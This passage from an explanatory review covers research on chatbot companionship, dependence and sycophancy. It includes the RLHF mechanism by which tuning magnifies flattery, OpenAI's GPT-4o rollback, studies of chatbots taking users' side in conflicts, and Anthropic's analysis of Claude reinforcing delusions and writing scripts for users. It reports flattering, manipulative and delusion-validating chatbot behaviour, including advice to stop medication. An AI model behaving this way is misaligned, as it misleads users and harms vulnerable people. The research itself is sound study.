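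The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the type of chatbot affected how much time people spent, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice, so holding time constant could distort the comparison. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

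Heavier users of the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. The study was a randomised trial, but this finding is a correlation because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. For example, a break-up in the second week could make a participant lonelier and also lead her to talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for her first-day scores wouldn't account for that.

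On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes.

The trial provides little evidence about very heavy use, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The analysis also included fewer than 40% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed tasks or surveys, so people who disliked the experience were more likely to be left out.

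Questionnaires may also miss what people mean by dependence. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), Milton, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 considered themselves dependent on AI. On existing scales, these 74 did not score as dependent. When participants described dependence in their own words, they mostly wrote about constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks. Someone can be dependent in that sense without feeling any affection for the chatbot.

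### Choosing AI for personal problems

A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), did find an effect of the assigned topic. Participants reported whether they would choose to talk to AI, a human, both or neither about personal issues. Over the 28 days, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

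| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 32% → 43% | 83% → 72% |
| Anything | 25% → 34% | 81% → 75% |
| Impersonal | 20% → 19% | 83% → 82% |

Because topics were assigned at random, the differences between the rows are better evidence of cause than the overall change. They suggest that having a personal conversation with AI makes people more willing to have another one. Preference for AI also rose in the middle row, which is the closest to ordinary use, even though only about a tenth of those conversations involved emotional support.

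Before the trial, 32% of the personal group and 20% of the impersonal group would already have chosen AI. Chance usually produces a smaller gap in groups of this size, and the many exclusions may have contributed to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences. However, they measured only what people said they would do, and most people still said they would choose a human.

The same researchers also ran shorter experiments in which people said whether they would rather tell an AI or a stranger about an emotional experience, and were then randomly assigned to text with one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI above the human listener mainly if they had wanted an AI, although a language model judged the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not they had. This matters for earlier studies in which AI outscored humans at comforting people, because most of those studies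 gave participants no choice and did not tell them who had written the replies.

Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that using AI for support leads people to choose it again. But their participant counts show that 68% of the AI group had preferred AI from the start, so that group's overall preference barely changed. The larger change was in the human group, where the share preferring AI fell from 62% to 46% after participants talked to a stranger who was much less judgemental than they had expected.

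### Does a chatbot that knows its user create more attachment?

Another Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tested personalisation directly. For 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

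People felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about the same amount with all three versions. Personalisation also had no clear effect on how deeply people said they had opened up, or on whether they later accepted impossible suggestions from the AI. But over the five days, the amount of personal information people typed increased faster among those given the version with memory, apparently without their noticing.

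The two personalised versions also made people less inclined to take advice after the first session. Memory can't explain this, because the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions telling the chatbot to personalise its replies may have caused it.

By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. The researchers report that comfort with asking humans had fallen in two of the groups but not among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary. This drop could be an early sign of AI displacing human advice, but there was no group without AI for comparison, and discussing strained relationships for five days might itself have made participants warier of asking friends.

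### Evidence of benefit

Young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said they turned to AI partners because the partners were always available, required little effort, did not judge them and spared them the guilt of burdening friends. Many also felt ashamed of the relationship. In a survey described in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), stronger attachment to an AI companion correlated with higher self-reported wellbeing but a less clear sense of identity.

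Trials of tools built to improve mental health provide stronger evidence. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. Adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety who used it improved more over four weeks than those on a waiting list.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, a wellbeing app for people who are not necessarily ill. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to either the app or a waiting list for six weeks. They asked the app group to use it at least twice a week, and those students used it on 3.5 days on average.

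By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list (*d* = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups but faster among students with the app, whose resilience and sense of belonging also grew. Mindfulness and general wellbeing held steady in the app group but declined in the waiting-list group. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

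The gains are modest, and most of the results were only just significant at the 5% level. People on a waiting list know they are missing out, so some of the difference may come from expectation or having something new to do. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. He also led the audit of companion apps in which Flourish was the only app that never used a manipulative farewell. These ties don't make the results wrong, but an independent trial would be useful.

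### How a purpose-built tool differs from a companion

Open-ended companions mainly offer more conversation, whereas Flourish uses conversation to lead students to other activities. A student records how she feels and talks briefly with a character called Sunnie, which then suggests an activity such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. A weekly report sums up her moods. Cachia and colleagues suspect that loneliness fell partly because the app encouraged students to approach other people.

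This is plausible, but the trial did not test it. A test would have to compare Flourish with an equally friendly chatbot that never suggests an activity. The difference in design is also a matter of degree, since Flourish rewards regular use with badges and streaks, much as a phone game does.

Wellbeing apps and companion apps also have different measures of success. Flourish, a wellbeing app, is working well if a student uses it for ten minutes a week and spends more time with friends. A companion app that earns money from advertising might earn more if she stayed in and kept talking to it.

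### When a companion changes or disappears

A company can change an AI companion's personality overnight or shut it down. In February 2023, Samantha Cole reported for Vice that users of Replika were in crisis after their companions began rejecting sexual role-play. One said it was "hurting like hell". That October, Rob Price reported in Business Insider that users of another app, Soulmate, were grieving after it closed. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and it soon restored the older model for paying customers.

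Such accounts show that some people suffer, but not how many, because journalists seek out the most upset people. Munira and Manikonda (2026) took a broader view in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, collecting 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character AI and matching each to the version of the app available at the time. Average ratings rose and fell from one version to the next. Common phrases in the reviews included "hate new update" and "bring back old c.ai".

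The 53,927 negative reviews were mostly about practical matters, including content filters, failed logins, advertisements, poor memory and duller replies. Words expressing sadness or anger were rare, and only slightly more common after updates that coincided with a large change in ratings. Fewer reviews mentioned loneliness, addiction or harm to mental health.

Most public complaints about updates therefore resemble complaints about any other app. But people are unlikely to express grief in an app review, and counting sad words can miss sadness expressed in other ways. For example, someone who writes "bring back the old one" may want a faster app or miss a particular character. Munira and Manikonda also did not follow individual users, so they could not tell whether anyone's distress lasted.

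Grief at losing an AI companion shows that some users depend on a product they do not control, but people also grieve for pets, so it is not evidence that having the companion was harmful. To find out how badly an update affects users, researchers would need to measure the same people's mood before and after it, which is difficult when companies change their models without warning.

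## Why chatbots flatter and what flattery does to users

Companies shape much of a chatbot's personality late in training, and a common method can teach it to flatter even if nobody wants it to.

### How ratings can teach flattery

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any reply. The company then tunes the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

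Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to quit his job to sell candles. One possible reply praises his courage, and another asks how he will pay the rent. If raters choose the praise a little more often, the reward model will score praise a little higher, and tuning can then lead the chatbot to praise users routinely.

Reward models commonly relate scores to choices with this formula, in which *rA* and *rB* are the scores of replies A and B:

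P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*rA* − *rB*)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If raters prefer the flattering reply 60% of the time, the gap between the scores must be:

*rA* − *rB* = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

Tuning pushes the chatbot towards high scores but penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about the best compromise between the two. The tuned chatbot uses each reply in proportion to its original share multiplied by an exponential of its score, for example:

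new share ∝ old share × exp(*r* / 0.1)

The number 0.1 sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller number means harder tuning. Here the flattering style gains on the candid one by a factor of exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 57.7. If the chatbot originally used each style half the time, it now flatters in:

57.7 / (57.7 + 1) = 98% of replies

Other starting points give these results:

| Raters who prefer flattery | Flattery before tuning | Penalty | Flattery after tuning |
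|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.1 | 86% |
| 51% | 50% | 0.1 | 60% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 2% |

As the last row shows, the same process nearly eliminates flattery if raters lean slightly against it.

The example assumes that there are only two styles, that all replies in a style get the same score, that the reward model captures raters' preferences perfectly and that tuning reaches the ideal compromise. Real replies differ in many other ways, and companies combine several kinds of reward. The 98% figure therefore illustrates how tuning can magnify a preference and is not a forecast for any product.

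Shapira and colleagues also tested the idea on real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, and for each question generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

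### How much raters favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. People might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake.

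Agreement is often right, though, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, took account of whether the user's claim deserved agreement. It examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and in many pairs the two replies were equally agreeable.

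The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points even when users made unjustified moral claims. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values, raters leaned slightly against agreement with such claims (−2.3 points).

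Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story in which raters teach chatbots to flatter. The worked example above suggests some caution, because tuning can magnify even a weak preference enough to matter. With ties excluded, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the two collections with the larger margins, almost the 60% assumed in that example. However, the agreeable replies may have won because they were better in other respects, and the study did not train a chatbot on these choices to find out.

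Flattery may also come from the AI models that companies increasingly use to grade replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for 20 values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on each set of criteria, and on an opposite set that played the value down. Models trained on the original criteria ended up agreeing inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite criteria. The gap had grown steadily during training, but it was small, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

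### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the updated model praised almost anything. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it also supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

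OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the causes. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

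The tests before release had also missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user data. It relied on users' approval both to train the model and to check it, so a reply that pleased people for bad reasons could get through both steps.

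Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that this weakness affects the whole industry. Developers treat what people like in the moment as a guide to what is good for them over time. A man can click thumbs-up seconds after a chatbot tells him to cut off his brother, but that rating can't reflect how he feels about the advice months later.

### What has changed since

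OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality problems block a launch. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither document reports whether these changes worked, but researchers have since tested newer models.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. On one set of questions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time, compared with 55% when they instructed it to put accuracy first. In another test, where a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer, the model's accuracy was 60% by default and 82% with the instruction. Sycophancy was still substantial, but the instruction reduced it considerably.

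In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, with some Claude models close to zero, which suggests that a chatbot can be useful without constantly agreeing.

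Personalisation may work against this progress. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were invented and the questions were designed to tempt the models, so the results show how sensitive the models are to a user's profile, not how often they agree inappropriately in ordinary use.

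### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Flattery may be especially harmful when someone asks for advice about a conflict, because a friend might have pointed out the person's own part in it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what people had done. On open questions seeking advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The paper puts the models' average rate "48% higher", apparently meaning 48 percentage points. The rate counts only replies that clearly took a side, which for the median model were 885 of 3,027.

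The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have produced a similar figure, about 50%.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, when the AI took their side.

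| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

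A friendly tone made no detectable difference to these judgements. Neither did believing that a human had written the reply, although people trusted the supposed human more than the AI.

The main weakness is that the experiment had no neutral group. In the live chats, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some or all of the difference could therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as support. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, so someone who refuses to apologise after the chatbot supports them may be right.

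A later experiment did include a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. After a single conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This gives a reason to doubt that flattery alone produced the large differences in the table, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, since people can feel more justified without blaming anyone else more.

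### Three weeks of flattering advice

That experiment was an addition to the paper's five main studies, which had 3,075 participants and examined how flattery affects people's view of their friends and family. The main studies also compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which agreed with users and supported their reasoning, with a neutral version, which presented several perspectives without taking a side.

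In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated the kinds of support they would want. They wanted much more understanding (*d* = 0.77) and validation (*d* = 0.64) from someone close to them than from an AI, but about as much practical information from either. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more understood (*d* = 0.54) and more validated (*d* = 0.73), but did not find it more informative. The sycophantic chatbot therefore provided the support people usually seek from those close to them.

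In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to, talked to a chatbot, and then imagined discussing the same problem with that person. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

The fourth study was a three-week randomised trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no AI. They chose from 16 topics, most of them about something unwise the person had done or was considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions.

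| Measure | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for close others over the chatbot as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (*d* = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (*d* = 0.20) |
| How much better people than the chatbot understood them | 0.13 points against 0.56 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference (*d* = −0.03) |
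| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference (*d* = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference (*d* = 0.01) |

People given the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. This shift appeared early and lasted for the three weeks. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives, although they saw other people just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that easy understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A mediation analysis fits this idea, but, as with Gerlich's survey, that kind of analysis can't establish the order of events.

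The difference in satisfaction is only 0.19 points, on a measure the researchers registered in advance as exploratory. The study also doesn't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral advice raised it. A comparison with the group without AI could have settled this, but its members completed only the first and last surveys, and the question about social satisfaction was in the weekly ones.

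In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues detected no effect on social health from a warm chatbot, which was also more sycophantic than the cool one. The two trials used different measures and topics, so both results could be right. Neither trial suggests that a few weeks of flattery makes people withdraw from their friends.

### Whether people want more flattery

In the fifth study, 500 people exchanged three messages with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

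In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also rated supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In the two experiments for which the paper reports this comparison, people said they were 13% more likely to return to the supportive AI. This suggests that a company could lose customers by making its chatbot more critical.

But adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot does not seem to make it more popular. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with chatbots, and another 198 get feedback on their emails. People found an accuracy-first chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the default one, but rated two extra-sycophantic versions no higher than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The default may already be about as agreeable as most people want, so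 competition for users might keep flattery at its present level instead of increasing it.

The writing study also shows that users' approval is a poor guide to quality. Their final emails were about equally good with all the chatbots, whatever they thought of the feedback.

### When flattering advice still helps

A chatbot can favour the user's opinion and still mention something the user hadn't considered. Conlon and Schwardmann tested which influence is stronger in an experiment with 1,500 people. It used 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and each person did ten. They said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, an extra-sycophantic one or neither, and made their decision.

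The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings, such as towards sharing or keeping the money, ended up closer together than people who had no chat, by 0.22 standard deviations on average across the tasks. Pushing people further in the direction they already favoured would have widened the gap. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

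Few researchers expected this result. Of the 249 who made predictions, 82% thought AI advice would drive people apart. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but its users did not end up clearly further apart than people without AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Frequent AI users moved away from their first leaning more than others did, which supports this. The study has an advantage over the experiments on conflicts because it compared AI advice with no AI at all. However, it mostly used tasks where facts and arguments help. Someone who has just quarrelled with her sister may be less inclined to discount praise, and the chatbot has only her account.

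### Reports of reinforced delusions

The most serious concern is that a chatbot may agree with a delusion, a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. News reports often call such cases "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that this is not a recognised diagnosis and the cases typically involve delusions, not hallucinations or disordered thinking. Some researchers therefore prefer "AI-associated delusions".

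*Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises several individual cases. One concerns a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum with no earlier psychiatric problems, who developed grandiose delusions and went into hospital repeatedly. He had slept very little, and his case involved more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours. Another man, aged 41, had a history of drug-induced psychosis, was taking hormones and had also barely slept. Such cases show that heavy chatbot use and delusions can occur together, but not which came first, since a person who is becoming manic may sleep less and type more.

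Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed a larger collection of 185 usable accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through its website. About half came from the people affected and half from relatives, partners or others. Clinicians who read the accounts judged that 102 involved delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned social isolation, and four relatives or others close to the person reported a death by suicide.

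The accounts were brief and unverified, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a delusion was present (kappa 0.52). Everyone had come to the website to report harm, so the proportions do not apply to chatbot users in general.

Many of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this period followed the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the introduction of memory across chats, but also that more people were using chatbots. The update was available for only a few days, so it can explain little of the pattern. The support group also began collecting these reports in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent events best.

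**Estimates of frequency.** *An Echo Chamber of One* cites OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time. The figure includes people who were already ill and whose conversations had nothing to do with their illness, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made unwell. It also misses anyone whose messages gave no sign of illness.

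None of this evidence shows how many people would have stayed well without a chatbot. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and with hundreds of millions of users, many people will become ill by coincidence while using one. Researchers can't ethically assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions. They can test the chatbots themselves, and *DelusionEval* (2026) does this for behaviour linked to delusions, but a bad reply in a test doesn't show how it would affect a patient.

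A chatbot could also worsen an illness it did not cause. In one case in *Lost in Delusion*, a chatbot reportedly advised a man with delusions to stop taking his prescribed medication, use more ketamine and cut all his social ties. That advice would be dangerous whether or not the chatbot had caused his delusions.

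## What large collections of real conversations show

A support group that collects reports of harm can't tell how common that harm is. Chatbot companies are better placed to find out because they hold the conversations of millions of users, most of whom never complain.

### Studying chats without reading them

Many of these conversations are private, so the companies have AI models read them instead of staff. The simplest method is an automated classifier, a language model that answers a fixed question about each conversation. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used one to check whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name such as "honey". The classifier could answer yes, no or unsure, and the researchers saw only the results.

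A classifier finds only the patterns it was set up to detect. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that also finds patterns nobody specified in advance. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as "asks for help wording a message to an ex-partner". Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. Researchers read the summaries and see the size of each group, much as Google Trends shows what people search for without showing who searched.

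*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, lists the safeguards. The model is instructed to leave out personal details, the system drops small groups (for example, those with fewer than 50 chats), and another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5.

Company staff still read some chats even when these methods are used. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews disturbing ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down on Claude's replies share the full conversation with Anthropic. Researchers can label some of these conversations by hand and compare their labels with the classifier's.

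### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied these methods to 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They rated each one's disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that it distorts the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic illustrates the three kinds with a person who is deciding whether to quit a job:

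- **Reality distortion:** Claude gives the person a false idea of how well other roles would suit them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** The person starts to put pay or job titles above the creative work they really care about.
- **Action distortion:** Claude drafts a cover letter that stresses qualifications the person doubts instead of their real motives, and they send it unchanged.

A conversation can have this potential without causing harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's position, which lets the doctor shape what patients believe and which treatments they can get, usually for their good. Losing a skill doesn't count as harm either, unless the person needs it to see the facts, judge by their own values or act on those values.

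The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: authority projection (treating the AI's judgement as superior), attachment, reliance or dependency (such as being unable to get through the day without it), and vulnerability (such as an acute crisis).

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the original 1.5 million. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on all seven scales. The table gives approximate rates among all 1.5 million.

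| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
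| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Each of the three severe kinds of distortion occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If no conversation had more than one kind, as many as 1 in 700 could have had at least one.

The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion varied widely by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of all conversations.

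In the most severe cases of reality distortion, Claude assured users that a coordinated network was stalking them, or that they were prophets. It endorsed what users already believed more often than it invented facts. In some cases of value judgement distortion, it called a user's partner "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. In cases of action distortion, it usually wrote a complete script, such as a romantic message with instructions on when to send it. Users generally asked for these verdicts and scripts, and rarely pushed back.

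The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me".

### How reliable the ratings are

To check the model's ratings, a person labelled 50 of the shared conversations on all seven scales. The model's rating matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Counting ratings within one level as agreement is lenient on a four-level scale, because "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". In a separate check, the small screening model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

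Fifty conversations are too few to show how often the model raises false alarms, and even a low rate matters when severe cases are rare. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 is severe, and the model flags all of these but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 500 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The screening step probably removes many false alarms, but Sharma and colleagues did not measure this, and they warn against treating their rates as precise.

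Some errors are visible in the results. Among the 539 conversations rated moderate or severe for authority projection, the second most common pattern was users making Claude call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. One group of conversations rated as moderately vulnerable consisted of long role-plays about fictional characters in crisis.

Distortion potential was generally higher in conversations with stronger amplifying factors. Part of this link may come from the method, because the same model rated both from the same text. For example, a user who keeps writing "tell me what to do" could score higher on authority projection, reliance and action distortion.

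### The rise between late 2024 and late 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the new models may have contributed. But it continued gradually over several months, and a change caused only by the release should have appeared at once. Conversations on high-risk topics also became more common, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics.

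Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better performance could also produce a rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, including 400 complaints about botched tasks and another 20 conversations with disempowerment potential. If a better model eliminates the botched tasks, users rate only 600 conversations, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 2% to 3.3% even though the number is still 20. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude itself became more disempowering.

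### Why users approved

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. This held across topics, so generous ratings of personal conversations don't fully explain it. This matters because companies often use people's approval to train their models. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message.

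Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values. This result is partly circular, since the classifier used expressions of regret as one sign of such actions. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, as one would expect if they did not know it was false.

### Personal advice in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a million conversations from March and April. In about 6% of conversations, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the requests for guidance, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09 = 0.33). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back,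 about twice the rate when they did not.

Requests for advice may be more common on ChatGPT. They make up 15% of conversations, and almost half of them are about relationships, according to an internal OpenAI document described in Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026). An employee gave the document to The New York Times, according to Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026). The two companies may define advice differently, so the 6% and 15% figures are only roughly comparable.

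### Emotional use of ChatGPT

The largest published analysis of emotional conversations with ChatGPT accompanied the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to check more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence. OpenAI reports nearly 40 million interactions, apparently because it counts each conversation once for each of about a dozen classifiers.

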